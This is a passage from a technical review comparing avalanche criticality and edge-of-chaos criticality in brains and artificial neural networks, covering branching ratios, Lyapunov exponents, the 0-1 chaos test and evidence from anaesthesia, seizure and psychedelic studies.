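The path the weights take during training can also be chaotic. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) measures how fast training runs with almost identical initial weights diverge, and finds positive Lyapunov exponents for some learning rates. These exponents measure divergence per weight update, while the comparison with brains requires exponents that measure how fast the network's activity diverges over time with the weights held fixed.

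Halving the learning rate doubles the curvature at which gradient descent becomes unstable, but it does not change the current network's activity. A feedforward network has no activity over time, yet it can still train at the edge of stability. Wei and colleagues suggest that the edge of stability and the edge of chaos may be related, since both affect the shape of the loss around the current weights, but they consider the question open.

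## Avalanche criticality and edge-of-chaos criticality as two transitions

Much of the experimental evidence that brains operate near a critical point comes from avalanches, not from Lyapunov exponents. In 2003 John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz recorded bursts of activity in cultured rat cortex with arrays of up to 60 electrodes. *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* (Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra, 2026) describes the two main results. The probability of a burst fell as the −3/2 power of its size, up to the size of the array, and activity in one region led on average to activity in one neighbouring region. Both results are expected at the transition between activity that dies out and activity that spreads.

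### The branching ratio

An avalanche starts when a unit becomes active in a silent network and ends when the network is silent again. The branching ratio is the average number of units that each active unit activates in turn. If it is 0.9, one active unit leads on average to 0.9 active units in the next step, 0.81 in the one after, and so on, for an average avalanche size of 10 including the first unit. At a ratio of 1 the average size is infinite, and above 1 some avalanches never end unless the network runs out of units.

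The table assumes that each active unit activates a random number of others, independently of the rest (a Poisson distribution).

| Branching ratio | Average size | Avalanches of 100 units or more | Avalanches of 10,000 units or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.7% | practically none |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7% | 0.17% |
| 1 | infinite | 8% | 0.8% |

At a ratio of 1, avalanches have no typical size, because avalanches 100 times larger are 10 times rarer whatever the starting size.

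In this simplest case, the probability that an avalanche lasts at least $T$ steps falls as $1/T$. The activity averaged over all avalanches, including those that have ended, stays at one unit per step, so those still running after $T$ steps must have about $T$ active units each. Their total size is therefore about $T^2$. An avalanche must then last more than about $\sqrt{s}$ steps to grow larger than $s$, and the probability of this is about $1/\sqrt{s}$. The probability of an exact duration or size falls one power faster than the probability of exceeding it, so the exponents are 2 for duration and 3/2 for size.

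The same reasoning works for other exponents. Suppose that the exponents are $\alpha_s$ for size and $\alpha_T$ for duration, and that the average size of avalanches lasting $T$ steps grows as $T^\gamma$. Avalanches that last longer than $T$ are then roughly those larger than $T^\gamma$, and equating the two probabilities gives the crackling-noise relation:

$$\gamma = \frac{\alpha_T - 1}{\alpha_s - 1}.$$

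For the branching process, this is $1/0.5 = 2$. Researchers often use the relation to test for criticality because they can measure all three exponents separately from a recording. But the derivation requires only power laws and a close link between avalanche size and duration, and Sipling and colleagues stress that the relation holds in any scale-invariant system, critical or not.

In a recording, an avalanche is a run of time bins that all contain activity. Wider bins merge neighbouring avalanches, so the exponents can depend on the bin width. According to Kanders and colleagues, size exponents reported since 2003 range from 1.5 to about 2.6, so the simple branching process does not describe every recording.

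### Spreading activity and growing disturbances

The branching ratio indicates whether activity spreads, while the largest Lyapunov exponent indicates whether a disturbance of ongoing activity grows. In a silent network the two criteria are equivalent, because activating one unit both disturbs the network and starts an avalanche.

The avalanche and edge-of-chaos transitions no longer coincide once the network is active. In the contact process at $r = 1.1$, activity sustains itself, but disturbances around the steady level die out. Conversely, the random network of Sompolinsky and colleagues is chaotic at a gain of 1.5, yet its average activity stays close to zero because increases in some units cancel decreases in others.

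*Second type of criticality in the brain uncovers rich multiple-neuron dynamics* (Dahmen, Grün and colleagues, 2019) explains the difference using eigenvalues. Each entry in its matrix of effective connections is the change in one neuron's firing probability caused by a single spike from another neuron. As in the analysis of the silent random network, each eigenvalue $\lambda$ belongs to a pattern of activity, or mode, that becomes unstable when the real part of $\lambda$ reaches 1. If $\lambda$ is real, the mode fades over a time $\tau/(1-\lambda)$, where $\tau$ is the neurons' response time. If $\tau$ is 10 milliseconds, the mode fades over 100 milliseconds at $\lambda = 0.9$ and over 1 second at $\lambda = 0.99$.

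The average connection strength and the variation around it affect different eigenvalues. In a network of $N$ neurons, an average strength $m$ produces a single eigenvalue of about $Nm$, whose mode raises or lowers the activity of all neurons together. Random variation with standard deviation $s$ spreads the other eigenvalues over a disc of radius $s\sqrt{N}$, as in the circular law. For example, in a network of 1,000 neurons with an average strength of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the collective mode's eigenvalue is 1 and the disc's radius is only 0.32. If the average is −0.001 and the standard deviation is 0.031, the collective mode's eigenvalue is −1, far from instability, but the disc's radius is 0.98.

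The first of these networks is at avalanche criticality and the other is close to edge-of-chaos criticality. Dahmen and colleagues derive different signatures for the two:

| Property | Avalanche criticality | Edge-of-chaos criticality |
|---|---|---|
| Slow modes | one, shared by all neurons | many, with a different mixture of neurons in each |
| Total activity | slow, strong fluctuations | fast, weak fluctuations |
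| Average covariance between neurons | high | close to zero |
| Spread of covariances | small | large |
| Principal components | one dominates | gradual decline |

A network can have both avalanche criticality and edge-of-chaos criticality, since its average connection strength and the variation around that average can change independently. But an electrode that sums over many neurons can reliably detect only the collective mode.

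### Estimates from monkeys and mice

Dahmen and colleagues looked for these signatures in 155 neurons of a macaque's motor cortex. They counted each neuron's spikes over 400 milliseconds at the start of 141 trials of a reaching task. The total activity fluctuated weakly and quickly, and the covariances averaged almost zero but varied widely from pair to pair. These results fit the right-hand column of the table.

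To estimate the distance to instability, they derived a formula for the radius of the disc:

$$\lambda_{\max} = \sqrt{1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{1+N\Delta^2}}}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the standard deviation of the covariances divided by the average variance of a single neuron's spike count. Strong indirect connections make neurons covary in many different ways, so $\Delta$ grows as the network approaches instability. In the monkey, $\Delta$ was 0.15. $N$ is the number of neurons in the whole local network. Dahmen and colleagues estimate that $N$ is 10,000 or more, so $\lambda_{\max}$ is at least 0.97.

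The result depends heavily on $N$, which nobody measured. An effective network of 1,200 neurons would give 0.90 for the same $\Delta$. The formula worked well in simulations of networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, with connections that depend on distance, and with spiking neurons.

In *Quasi-universal scaling in mouse-brain neuronal activity stems from edge-of-instability critical dynamics*, Morales, Di Santo and Muñoz (2021) applied the formula to 16 regions of the mouse brain at rest. Assuming 10,000 neurons in each region, they obtained an average of 0.978, with most regions between 0.96 and 0.99. They also fitted the prediction for a random linear network to all the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The two methods gave similar results when both used the number of neurons actually recorded.

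Morales and colleagues used these estimates partly because they could not identify the transition from power laws. When they merged correlated neurons into ever larger blocks, the activity followed power laws in every region, but unconnected neurons can produce similar power laws if they share a hidden, fluctuating input.

These are the most direct estimates for either kind of criticality, but they concern linear instability rather than chaos. Schuecker and colleagues showed that a network with fluctuating input can become locally unstable well before it becomes chaotic. Values of 0.97 or 0.98 would therefore place the cortex on the ordered side of the edge of chaos, with many slow modes and possibly still some distance from the transition.

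Researchers have also found avalanches in the motor cortex of awake macaques, in electrical signals that pool many neurons. *Maintained avalanche dynamics during task-induced changes of neuronal activity in nonhuman primates* reports that they persist in premotor and prefrontal cortex while monkeys perform tasks. Avalanches in spiking activity seem to depend more on the animal's state. *Spontaneous cortical activity is transiently poised close to criticality* found signs of avalanche criticality in the visual cortex when activity was synchronized, which coincided with long periods of eye closure, and subcritical activity when the eyes were open. The weak total activity that Dahmen and colleagues recorded is hard to reconcile with avalanche criticality in the same neurons at the same time, though different regions or moments could differ.

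### Models in which the transitions coincide

The two transitions do coincide in some models. *Is cortical criticality unique?* (Kanders and Stoop, 2018) identifies two early examples: a network of binary units that activate one another at random, by Clayton Haldeman and John Beggs (2005), and a network of continuous-valued rate units, by Marcelo Magnasco and colleagues (2009). The units in both models have no dynamics of their own.

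*Critical excitation-inhibition balance in dense neural networks* (Baumgarten and Bornholdt, 2019) gives a more recent example, using a network whose units switch on when excitatory inputs outnumber inhibitory ones by more than a threshold. Baumgarten and Bornholdt flipped one unit and counted how many units differed at the next step as a result. This number, the sensitivity, passes through 1 when about 60% of the connections are excitatory. Below 1, almost every unit is frozen in one state, and above 1, units keep switching. At a sensitivity of 1, the sizes and durations of avalanches followed power laws.

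It is easy to see why the two transitions coincide in a network that would otherwise be silent or frozen, because every change is then a consequence of the disturbance. The cortex is neither silent nor frozen, and Baumgarten and Bornholdt also note that almost all units are constantly active at this critical point, which makes it a poor model of the brain. They found another critical point at low activity, in networks whose units form clusters and are each either purely excitatory or purely inhibitory.

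### A spiking network with chaos on both sides

Kanders and Stoop tested whether the two transitions still coincide when the units are more like real neurons. They simulated 128 neurons, 80% of them excitatory, using a two-variable model that reproduces most known firing patterns. One neuron fired spontaneously and drove the rest, and every neuron also received occasional random spikes. They varied only one parameter, the strength of all connections.

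At a strength of 0.139, the network passed the usual tests for avalanche criticality. Avalanche sizes and durations followed power laws with exponents of 2.41 and 2.93. The crackling-noise relation predicts $\gamma = 1.37$ from these exponents, and the measured value was also 1.37. The size distribution hardly depended on the bin width, and long avalanches had roughly the same shape after rescaling. Large avalanches were exponentially rare at a strength of 0.13, and at 0.15 there were too many.

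The largest Lyapunov exponent was positive at all three connection strengths, at 17.8 per second for both 0.13 and 0.139 and 16.4 per second for 0.15. If this transition were also the edge of chaos, the exponent should have been negative at 0.13 and positive at 0.15. The network did become more chaotic overall as its connections grew stronger, with the sum of the positive exponents rising from 28 to 46 to 88 per second.

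The chaos may come from a single neuron. Kanders and Stoop tested the spontaneously firing neuron and found an exponent of 20 per second in isolation and 18 with random input, almost the same as for the whole network. A system's largest exponent is at least as large as that of any independent part, so with one chaotic neuron, the network's largest exponent would not reveal a transition among the other 127.

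This is a strong objection to the claim that the network's collective dynamics have no edge of chaos at 0.139. It does not affect the finding that a network can pass every avalanche test while its largest exponent is far from zero, so avalanches still do not prove an edge of chaos. The three or four other positive exponents below and at the avalanche point suggest that the instability extends beyond the one neuron, but their number roughly matches the number of neurons it contacts directly. A better test would replay a fixed recording of that neuron's spikes to the remaining neurons and measure their driven exponent. Kanders and colleagues repeated the comparison in many networks with varied connections and neurons and again did not find the two transitions together, but these networks had the same kind of chaotic driver.

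### Nanowires under constant and alternating voltage

*Avalanches and edge-of-chaos learning in neuromorphic nanowire networks* (Hochstetter, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) offers a comparison with a physical system whose units are not chaotic, a tangle of coated silver wires. Each junction between two wires becomes more conductive under sufficient voltage and gradually reverts without it, so it retains a trace of past input.

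Under a constant voltage close to the threshold where a conducting path first forms across the network, junctions switched in avalanches. In the experiments, the exponents were about 2.05 for size, 2.25 for duration and 1.2 for $\gamma$, consistent with the crackling-noise relation. However, the conductance jumps at the threshold, so the transition is discontinuous and not strictly a critical point.

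Simulated networks under an alternating voltage could be ordered or chaotic, depending on the voltage's amplitude and frequency. Hochstetter and colleagues used them as reservoirs to convert a triangular wave into other shapes. The networks could not double the wave's frequency when the Lyapunov exponent was below about −0.5 per second, and did so best at about −0.1. On the easiest task, conversion to a sine wave, they performed no better near the edge of chaos. The harder tasks went best when the exponent was close to zero, but avalanches there did not follow power laws over any useful range.

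The same kind of network thus shows both signatures, but under different inputs. The missing power laws are weaker evidence than they seem, because a rapidly changing voltage starts new avalanches before old ones have ended, which makes them hard to separate. Still, computation improved without any sign of critical avalanches.

### Deep networks and absorbing states

The strongest mathematical link between the two transitions comes from deep networks. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (Tamai, Okubo and colleagues, 2023) treats the edge of chaos as an absorbing-state transition. An absorbing state is one that a system can enter but never leave, such as silence in the case of spreading activity. For deep networks, Tamai and colleagues use the state in which two inputs produce identical signals, since signals that are identical in one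 layer stay identical in all later ones.

The order parameter is then $1-c$, the remaining difference between the two signals. For tanh and similar activation functions, wide fully connected networks have the same exponents as the contact process. Just inside the chaotic phase, the final difference is proportional to the distance from the critical point, and the depth scale diverges as one over this distance. At the critical point, the difference falls as $1/l$ with the number of layers $l$, just as activity in the contact process falls as $1/t$ with time. In simulations, convolutional networks behaved like directed percolation, a model of activity that spreads only between neighbours.

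But in these networks the difference between two signals spreads through the layers, rather than activity. A tanh network with biases is active in every layer, whether or not the two signals have merged. Two transitions can also share exponents without being the same. Dahmen and colleagues give the example of liquids and magnets, whose critical points obey the same laws on large scales although one concerns density and the other magnetization. Tamai and colleagues have shown that the edge of chaos in these networks is a critical point with universal exponents, but their result does not show whether such a network would produce avalanches.

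### Power laws without a critical point

Power-law avalanches may not show that a network is at avalanche criticality. In *Memory in neural activity*, Sun, Sipling and colleagues (2024) simulated a common model of the cortex in which activity consumes a resource that recovers slowly. When recovery was slow enough, avalanche sizes and durations followed power laws over a wide range of settings. They interpret this range as a whole phase with long-range correlations. Sipling and colleagues report that it spans ratios of slow to fast timescales from about 25 to 82. Below this range there was hardly any activity, and above it activity never stopped.

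The proposed explanation is that resources act as a memory. Activity depletes a region's resources, which affects the next avalanche to arrive, so distant regions become correlated through a history of shared activity. Neurons do depend on such resources, including energy and the vesicles that hold neurotransmitters, which take seconds or longer to recover.

Haldeman and Beggs used drugs to increase excitation or inhibition in cortical tissue. The two changes moved the avalanches away from a power law in opposite directions, as expected on either side of a critical point. This is reasonable evidence for a transition between two regimes, but the tissue could also have started inside a phase with power-law avalanches, since a strong enough drug would push it across the phase's borders. To distinguish these explanations, Sipling and colleagues propose slowing the energy supply of cultured neurons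 in small steps. Near a critical point, small changes should soon make large avalanches exponentially rare, whereas inside a phase the power laws should persist.

A system with a slow resource can also have a critical point. *Simulating neural network criticality and resource dynamics with Rydberg gases* (Mischke, Ott and colleagues, 2026) used an ultracold gas in which excited atoms help to excite others at a certain distance. The atoms serve as the resource, which the gas slowly loses and a laser replenishes. As the density increased, the gas passed from almost no activity to sustained activity close to where the calculated branching ratio is 1. Correlations between excitations were strongest near this point, where avalanches also followed power laws and had a common shape. The study acknowledges the objection about long-range order but does not answer it for brains. Its evidence is still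 stronger than power laws alone, because the experimenters could move the system across the transition.

The existence of a whole phase is unproven. The evidence comes largely from simulations of finite networks, in which a broad region around a critical point can look like a phase. Sipling and colleagues concede that nobody has derived the phase diagram of these models analytically.

Evidence for one transition is therefore not evidence for the other. Avalanches in a brain recording do not determine the sign of the largest Lyapunov exponent, and an image classifier initialized at the edge of chaos may not have anything resembling an avalanche.

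## Estimating closeness to chaos in conscious and unconscious brains

Researchers cannot infer the sign of the largest Lyapunov exponent from avalanches, so they need a more direct measure to test whether conscious brains operate near the edge of chaos. In an artificial network, they can compute the Jacobian at every step or run a second copy from a slightly disturbed state. They can do neither in a brain, because they do not know its equations and cannot return it to an earlier state to rerun it with a small change. They have only a limited number of noisy signals, most of which sum the activity of many thousands of neurons.

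Toker and colleagues applied a test for chaos to brain recordings from several states of consciousness. They checked the test on a model of the cortex whose Lyapunov exponents they could estimate.

### The 0-1 test

The 0-1 test for chaos, which Gottwald and Melbourne devised, treats a recorded signal as instructions for a walk on a plane. *A simple method for detecting chaos in nature* gives the rule. At step $n$, the walker moves a distance $\phi(n)$, the value of the signal, in a direction that turns by a fixed angle $c$ at every step:

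$$p(n+1) = p(n) + \phi(n)\cos(cn), \qquad q(n+1) = q(n) + \phi(n)\sin(cn).$$

If the signal is constant, all steps have the same length and the walker moves in a circle. Other regular signals also keep the walker within a limited area for almost every angle. If the signal is chaotic, the steps do not cancel and the walker drifts away as in a random walk.

In a random walk, the mean squared distance from an earlier position grows in proportion to the number of steps since then. The test's result, K, measures how closely the walker follows this pattern, from about 0 for a periodic signal to about 1 for a chaotic one. Some angles match a rhythm in the signal and make the walker move steadily away, so researchers repeat the calculation with many random angles and take the median K.

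In a finite recording, K takes values between 0 and 1 that rise with the degree of chaos, but unlike the largest Lyapunov exponent, it has no fixed value that marks the edge. In an infinitely long recording, K would be 1 for any chaotic signal, however weak the chaos. A K near 0 does not show that the largest exponent is negative, because a self-sustaining rhythm also gives a K near 0 and its largest exponent is zero.

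Noise is the main difficulty, because a random signal also produces a random walk. Suppose a periodic signal contains independent noise with a tenth of the signal's variance. After 100 steps, the noise has added ten times the signal's variance to the mean squared distance, while the periodic part's contribution stays bounded. Later versions of the test work with moderate noise, but a high K still indicates chaos only if the signal comes from a mostly deterministic process. Toker and colleagues compared their recordings with randomized versions and concluded that most met this condition. They also found no difference in randomness between states of consciousness.

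### From recordings to slow oscillations

The recordings came from electrodes on the surface of the cortex (ECoG), from sensors that pick up the brain's magnetic field outside the head (MEG), and from electrodes on the scalp (EEG). Toker and colleagues processed each channel of each trial in four steps:

1. Separate the power spectrum into a smooth background, which falls with frequency, and the peaks that rise above it.
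2. Find the slowest peak between 1 and 6 Hz and filter out everything faster than its upper edge. The average cutoff was 3.27 Hz. Channels without such a peak drop out of the analysis.
3. Keep only the local maxima and minima of the filtered signal, because the test requires discrete steps.
4. Compute K.

The filter keeps only slow activity because the cortical model simulates only activity below about 4 Hz. The procedure leaves little data per trial, since a signal that oscillates at about 3 Hz has some 60 maxima and minima in the patients' 10-second trials. Taking medians over many channels and trials reduces the random error in K, but not any bias from such short series.

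The choice of filter also affects the results. With one fixed cutoff for everyone, the overall pattern was similar, but the results for individual states were less consistent.

### The model of the cortex

Steyn-Ross, Steyn-Ross and Sleigh developed the cortical model, which describes the average activity of excitatory and inhibitory populations instead of individual neurons. Its settings include the strength of inhibition and of gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between inhibitory neurons. Stronger inhibition with slightly weaker gap junctions simulates anaesthesia with drugs such as propofol, which enhance the effect of the inhibitory transmitter GABA. Much weaker gap junctions simulate a generalized seizure, which involves the whole cortex.

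Toker and colleagues simulated waking, anaesthesia, seizures and 773 other settings. They estimated the largest Lyapunov exponent by switching off the model's noise and measuring how quickly two nearly identical runs diverged. With the noise on, they measured the signal's Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low for repetitive signals because they compress well.

Complexity was highest where the exponent was close to zero. The simulated waking state was weakly chaotic and near this peak, anaesthesia was strongly chaotic, and seizures were periodic. K correlated with the exponent at 0.84, and at 0.83 when both runs received identical noise, which makes the exponent a driven exponent. K therefore accounts for about 70% of the variation in either exponent, which is enough to rank states that are far apart but not to locate the edge precisely.

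The model also shows how hard it is to single out one transition. Its waking state is close to four critical points, including the onset of chaos. In the original account of the model, anaesthesia crosses only one of the four, a transition from high to low firing. A change in K under anaesthesia could therefore accompany another transition that matters more for consciousness than the onset of chaos.

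### Results across states of consciousness

The table shows the direction of each change relative to the same subjects' waking state (for LSD, a placebo session). The last column gives Toker and colleagues' interpretation.

| State | Subjects | K | Complexity | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal waking | all but the injured patients | baseline | baseline | weakly chaotic, near the edge |
| Anaesthesia with GABA-enhancing drugs | 3 people, 2 macaques | higher | lower | strongly chaotic |
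| Generalized seizure | 3 people | lower | lower | periodic |
| LSD | 16 people | slightly lower | higher | closer to the edge, from the chaotic side |
| Unconsciousness after brain injury | 4 people | higher in 3, lower in 1 | lower on one of three measures | differs between patients |

Complexity therefore rises and then falls as K increases. A statistical test confirmed this shape for two of the three versions of the complexity measure. (The article's text states the reverse in places, but its table of results is clear.) Neither the filter cutoff nor the share of slow activity in the signal explained the differences in K between states.

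The evidence that waking activity lies on the chaotic side depends mainly on LSD. The drug lowered K and raised complexity, and people with a larger change in K tended to report a more intense experience. If complexity peaks at the edge, as it does in the model, LSD moved the cortex towards the edge by making it less chaotic, so the cortex must have started on the chaotic side. This inference relies on two indirect measures. Toker and colleagues warn that K varies more near the edge and depends on how researchers process the signal, so it could place waking activity on the wrong side. In their model, some settings on the periodic side also had high complexity.

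The measured values show that slow activity becomes more irregular under these anaesthetics and more regular during seizures, though they do not place any state at an exponent of zero. A theory in which unconsciousness always means too much order, or always too much chaos, would not predict these opposite changes.

### Patients recovering from brain injury

For clinical use, Toker and colleagues converted K into a score that is highest at a chosen value $\alpha$. The score is $K/\alpha$ when K is below $\alpha$ and $(1-K)/(1-\alpha)$ when it is above. With $\alpha = 0.85$, a K of 0.5 gives a score of 0.59, a K of 0.85 gives 1, and a K of 0.95 gives 0.33.

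They tried 19 values of $\alpha$ on the 12 subjects with recordings from both conscious and unconscious states: five from the anaesthesia group, three from the seizure group and four with traumatic brain injury. The score was higher in conscious states at $\alpha = 0.85$, and the difference remained significant after correction for testing 19 values. The score also rose in all four injured patients as they regained consciousness.

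Four patients are too few to establish a clinical index, and the choice of 0.85 was based partly on their data. Some had received painkillers or anaesthetics on the day of the recording, but the researchers could not determine when. The bedside examination could not distinguish an unconscious patient from one who was conscious but unable to respond. Scores in the two states also overlapped between patients, so the measure seems better suited to tracking one person over time than to diagnosis.

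### Cortex and thalamus

In *Criticality supports cross-frequency cortical-thalamic information transfer during conscious states* (2024), Toker, Müller and colleagues extended the approach to the thalamus, a deep structure that exchanges signals with most of the cortex. They reanalysed simultaneous recordings from both regions in ten people with essential tremor, nine rats under propofol, seven rats with spontaneous seizures, and five mice given the psychedelic 5-MeO-DMT. This time they computed K for activity between 1 and 13 Hz.

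K rose under propofol in the rats ($p = 0.002$). It also tended to rise in the people, but not significantly ($p = 0.065$). K fell during seizures ($p = 0.0078$) and after the psychedelic ($p = 0.0312$). The three significant values are the smallest the test can give for nine, seven and five animals, so every animal in these groups changed in the predicted direction. The human result is weaker evidence, based on one minute awake and one minute under anaesthesia for each patient.

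The study also found that communication between the cortex and thalamus changed with consciousness. During waking, slow activity (1–13 Hz) in each region carried information that appeared in fast activity (52–104 Hz) in the other. This transfer weakened in both directions under propofol and during seizures. The psychedelic strengthened it from cortex to thalamus but not from thalamus to cortex.

In a new model that included the thalamus and the basal ganglia, the transfer was strongest when the Lyapunov exponent was close to zero. But Toker and colleagues set the model's 185 free parameters with an optimization algorithm designed to find a weakly chaotic waking state and a strongly chaotic anaesthetized one, so the level of chaos in each state is an assumption of the model. The decline in transfer from the waking state to the anaesthetized one is more of a prediction, although the algorithm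 also had to keep fast activity weak under anaesthesia, which could reduce the transfer by itself.

A review by Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), *Advances in local field potential research in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, reports the direction incorrectly. It says that anaesthesia pushed the dynamics toward "excessive order", whereas the original study found more chaos. The review also notes that nobody has yet tested criticality directly in thalamic recordings from patients with prolonged disorders of consciousness. In the closest result it describes, from 23 such patients, a moderately stable theta rhythm (4–8 Hz) in the central thalamus predicted recovery better than a very stable or an irregular one. This resembles an optimum between order and chaos, although a rhythm's stability is a different measure from a Lyapunov exponent.

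### Eigenvalues of fitted linear models

Other researchers estimate stability by fitting a linear model to the recording,

$$x_{t+1} = A\,x_t + \text{noise},$$

where $x_t$ lists the values of all channels at one moment. The eigenvalues of the fitted matrix $A$ indicate how long each pattern of activity lasts. At 1,000 samples per second, a pattern whose eigenvalue has an absolute value of 0.99 fades over about a tenth of a second, and one with 0.999 over about a second. At 1 it would never fade, which marks the edge of instability. Refitting the model in short, overlapping windows shows how stability changes over time.

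Alonso, Proekt and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamical criticality during induction of anesthesia in human ECoG recordings*, applied this method to recordings from people receiving propofol. In the waking recordings, many patterns were at the edge of instability. The results supported their hypothesis that anaesthesia makes the dynamics more stable. Solovey and colleagues (2015) reported that anaesthesia also made the dynamics more stable in macaques. *Single-trial classification of awareness state during anesthesia by measuring critical dynamics* found that the method can reliably distinguish waking from anaesthetized macaques across anaesthetics that act in different ways.

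These findings appear to contradict the 0-1 test results, and differences between recordings cannot fully explain the conflict. Two of Solovey's four datasets came from the same macaque recordings that Toker and colleagues used, yet Solovey's analysis found more stability under propofol and Toker's found more chaos. Toker and colleagues argue that the linear method assumes a random, linear process, which their own analysis of the signals does not support. They also argue that the method's eigenvalues show only that activity will not grow without limit.

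That objection is reasonable, because stronger chaos can look like greater stability in a linear model. In the random network of Sompolinsky and colleagues, correlations last about 20 response times at a gain of 1.1 and about 6 at a gain of 1.5. If these correlations decayed exponentially, a linear model fitted to one unit, with one sample per response time, would have an eigenvalue of 0.95 at the lower gain and 0.85 at the higher. The more chaotic network would look more stable because its correlations decay faster. Both methods could then be detecting the same change in the macaques. This remains a conjecture, and the two methods also examine different frequencies. The 0-1 test used only the slowest oscillations, while Alonso and colleagues found changes in fast activity.

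Measurement noise could also contribute, since it raises K but lowers fitted eigenvalues. For a single channel with a true eigenvalue of 0.95, noise with a tenth of the signal's variance reduces the estimate to about 0.86. Under propofol, fast activity weakens and becomes more vulnerable to noise, so part of its apparent stabilization may be an artefact. Slow activity becomes stronger, so noise is a less likely explanation for the rise in K.

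The most recent independent evidence supports stabilization. Zhao, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Cortical connectivity, local dynamics and stability correlates of global conscious states*, recorded MEG from 15 people who inhaled increasing amounts of xenon while pressing buttons to identify tones. They fitted a nonlinear model of 78 connected cortical regions to each recording and updated its parameters continuously. As responsiveness declined, the fitted dynamics became more stable.

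This method does not assume linearity, but its result depends on the model's equations being approximately right. The result is also not a failed replication of the 0-1 results, because the drugs were different. Xenon probably reduces excitation by blocking NMDA receptors, while the anaesthetics in the 0-1 studies enhance inhibition, so they could move the cortex in different directions. A direct test would apply both methods to the same people under the same drug and in the same frequency range.

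### Propofol and ketamine

Ketamine helps to separate consciousness from responsiveness. People under ketamine may not react to touch or pain but often later report vivid dreams or out-of-body experiences, whereas propofol seems to abolish experience almost entirely. Varley, Sporns and colleagues (2020), in *Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics*, compared avalanches under the two drugs in one macaque with 128 electrodes on its cortex, using four waking recordings and two for each drug.

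An event was a peak at least four standard deviations from a channel's average, and the time bins lasted one millisecond. Avalanche sizes plausibly followed a power law from about 16 to 379 events in the waking state, but only from 2 to 48 under propofol. The average range under ketamine was 14 to 347, almost the same as in the waking state.

The ketamine average is doubtful, however. For one of the two ketamine sessions, the published table lists identical exponents and ranges for the drugged and waking recordings, which looks like a copying error. In the other session, the range under ketamine was 6 to 60, much closer to the range under propofol. Other measures still separate the drugs. The whole distribution of avalanche sizes differed from the waking one by 0.46 under ketamine and 1.77 under propofol, on a scale where 0 means identical. A measure of complexity fell by about a third under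 ketamine and about nine tenths under propofol.

Part of the propofol effect may come from a drop in the number of events rather than a change in how they spread. Across all 128 channels, about 0.12 events occurred per millisecond in the waking state and 0.01 under propofol. When events are that rare, separate bursts seldom merge by chance, so avalanches become shorter even if the dynamics stay the same.

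The tests for criticality did not single out the conscious state either. The data deviated from the crackling-noise relation by 35% in waking, 25% under ketamine and 11% under propofol, the opposite order to the one Varley and colleagues had expected. In all three states, avalanche distributions from half, a quarter and an eighth of the channels became similar after rescaling, as they should near a critical point. The results suggest that large avalanches are more common when experience persists, but not that the cortex leaves a critical point when experience ends.

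The monkey's recordings come from Neurotycho, a public collection. *Topological analysis of differential effects of ketamine and propofol anaesthesia* points out that many studies of drug-induced unconsciousness have used the collection's anaesthesia recordings. Several papers that report similar results in macaques may therefore be based on the same one or two animals.

### Comparison with the methods for artificial networks

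The first two methods in the table require access to the network itself. The others work on recordings.

| Method | Quantity measured | Equations needed? | Effect of noise | Effect of filtering and unrecorded units | Transition detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponents from Jacobians | growth of disturbances in every direction | yes | none if one treats it as a known input | none, because all units are accessible | order to chaos |
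| Divergence of two copies | growth of one disturbance | no, but one must be able to rerun the network | none if both copies receive the same noise | none | order to chaos |
| 0-1 test | irregularity of a signal | no | raises K | depends on the filter; a sum can hide chaos in single units | periodic to chaotic motion |
| Fitted linear model | how long patterns last | no, but it assumes linearity | measurement noise makes patterns look more stable | smoothing makes patterns look longer-lasting; unrecorded areas distort the fit | linear instability |
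| Spread of covariances | strength of indirect connections | no, but it assumes linearity | too few trials widen the spread | requires the size of the whole network | linear instability of many patterns |
| Avalanche statistics | spread of bursts | no | requires a threshold | unrecorded units break up large avalanches | silence to spreading activity |

None of the methods applied to recordings measures the driven exponent directly. For example, a stable reservoir that receives the chaotic Lorenz signal has a negative driven exponent, but its activity is as irregular as the input, so the 0-1 test would classify it as chaotic. The cortex also receives irregular input, so a higher K could reflect a change in that input or in the cortex's own stability.

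### Checks on systems with known exponents

Researchers have checked the 0-1 test against known exponents, but mostly in models of average activity. Toker and colleagues did so in the cortical model, and in the 2024 model K had a correlation of 0.76 with the exponent. The recorded signal in those models is close to the variable that generates the dynamics, whereas a signal recorded from a brain is a sum over many neurons and may reveal little about disturbances in individual ones. Dahmen and colleagues tested their covariance formula on simulated networks, but only for linear instability. Zhao and colleagues report that their fitting method recovers the parameters of simulated cortical models with errors below 6%, but this does not check the exponents.

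Known systems can also provide training data for machine learning. In *Chaos Detection in Noisy Signals Using Refined Signal Representations*, Harężlak, Augustyn and colleagues (2026) trained an LSTM to classify short signals from standard chaotic and non-chaotic systems, then tested it on other systems with added noise. They eventually aim to detect chaos in biological signals. Grouping the training signals by similar starting states generally improved accuracy, but not for every type and level of noise. All their non-chaotic examples were linear systems, so the task was easier than distinguishing weak from strong chaos in a brain.

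A more relevant check would use a large recurrent network with realistic, fluctuating input. Researchers could compute its driven exponent from the Jacobians, then sum the activity of many units into a few artificial electrodes, add noise, filter the result, and apply the brain methods without knowing the exponent. If K or the fitted eigenvalues tracked the driven exponent on both sides of zero, measurements from brains and artificial networks could be compared. None of the brain studies described here reports such a test.

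## Tuning by a designer and regulation by the brain

A brain and an artificial network could be equally close to a critical point and stay there for different reasons. An engineer usually sets the network's distance from that point once, whereas the brain seems to restore its distance after a disturbance.

### Setting the distance once

*Phase Transition Adaptation* (Gallicchio, Micheli and Silvestri, 2021) describes the usual way to initialize a reservoir. The engineer draws random weights, for example between −1 and 1, computes the spectral radius of the matrix, and multiplies every weight by the desired radius divided by the computed one. This works because multiplying a matrix by a constant multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same constant. With 1,000 units, the initial radius is about 18, so a radius of 0.9 requires multiplying the weights by about 0.05. The corresponding step for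 a deep network is to choose the weight and bias variances before training.

The spectral radius does not depend on the input. By the mean-field condition given earlier, a large discrete-time tanh network whose units each receive independent noise of standard deviation 0.39 has its edge of chaos at a gain, and therefore a spectral radius, of 1.47. If an engineer fixes the weights there and the strength of the input later changes, the mean-field equations give the following values.

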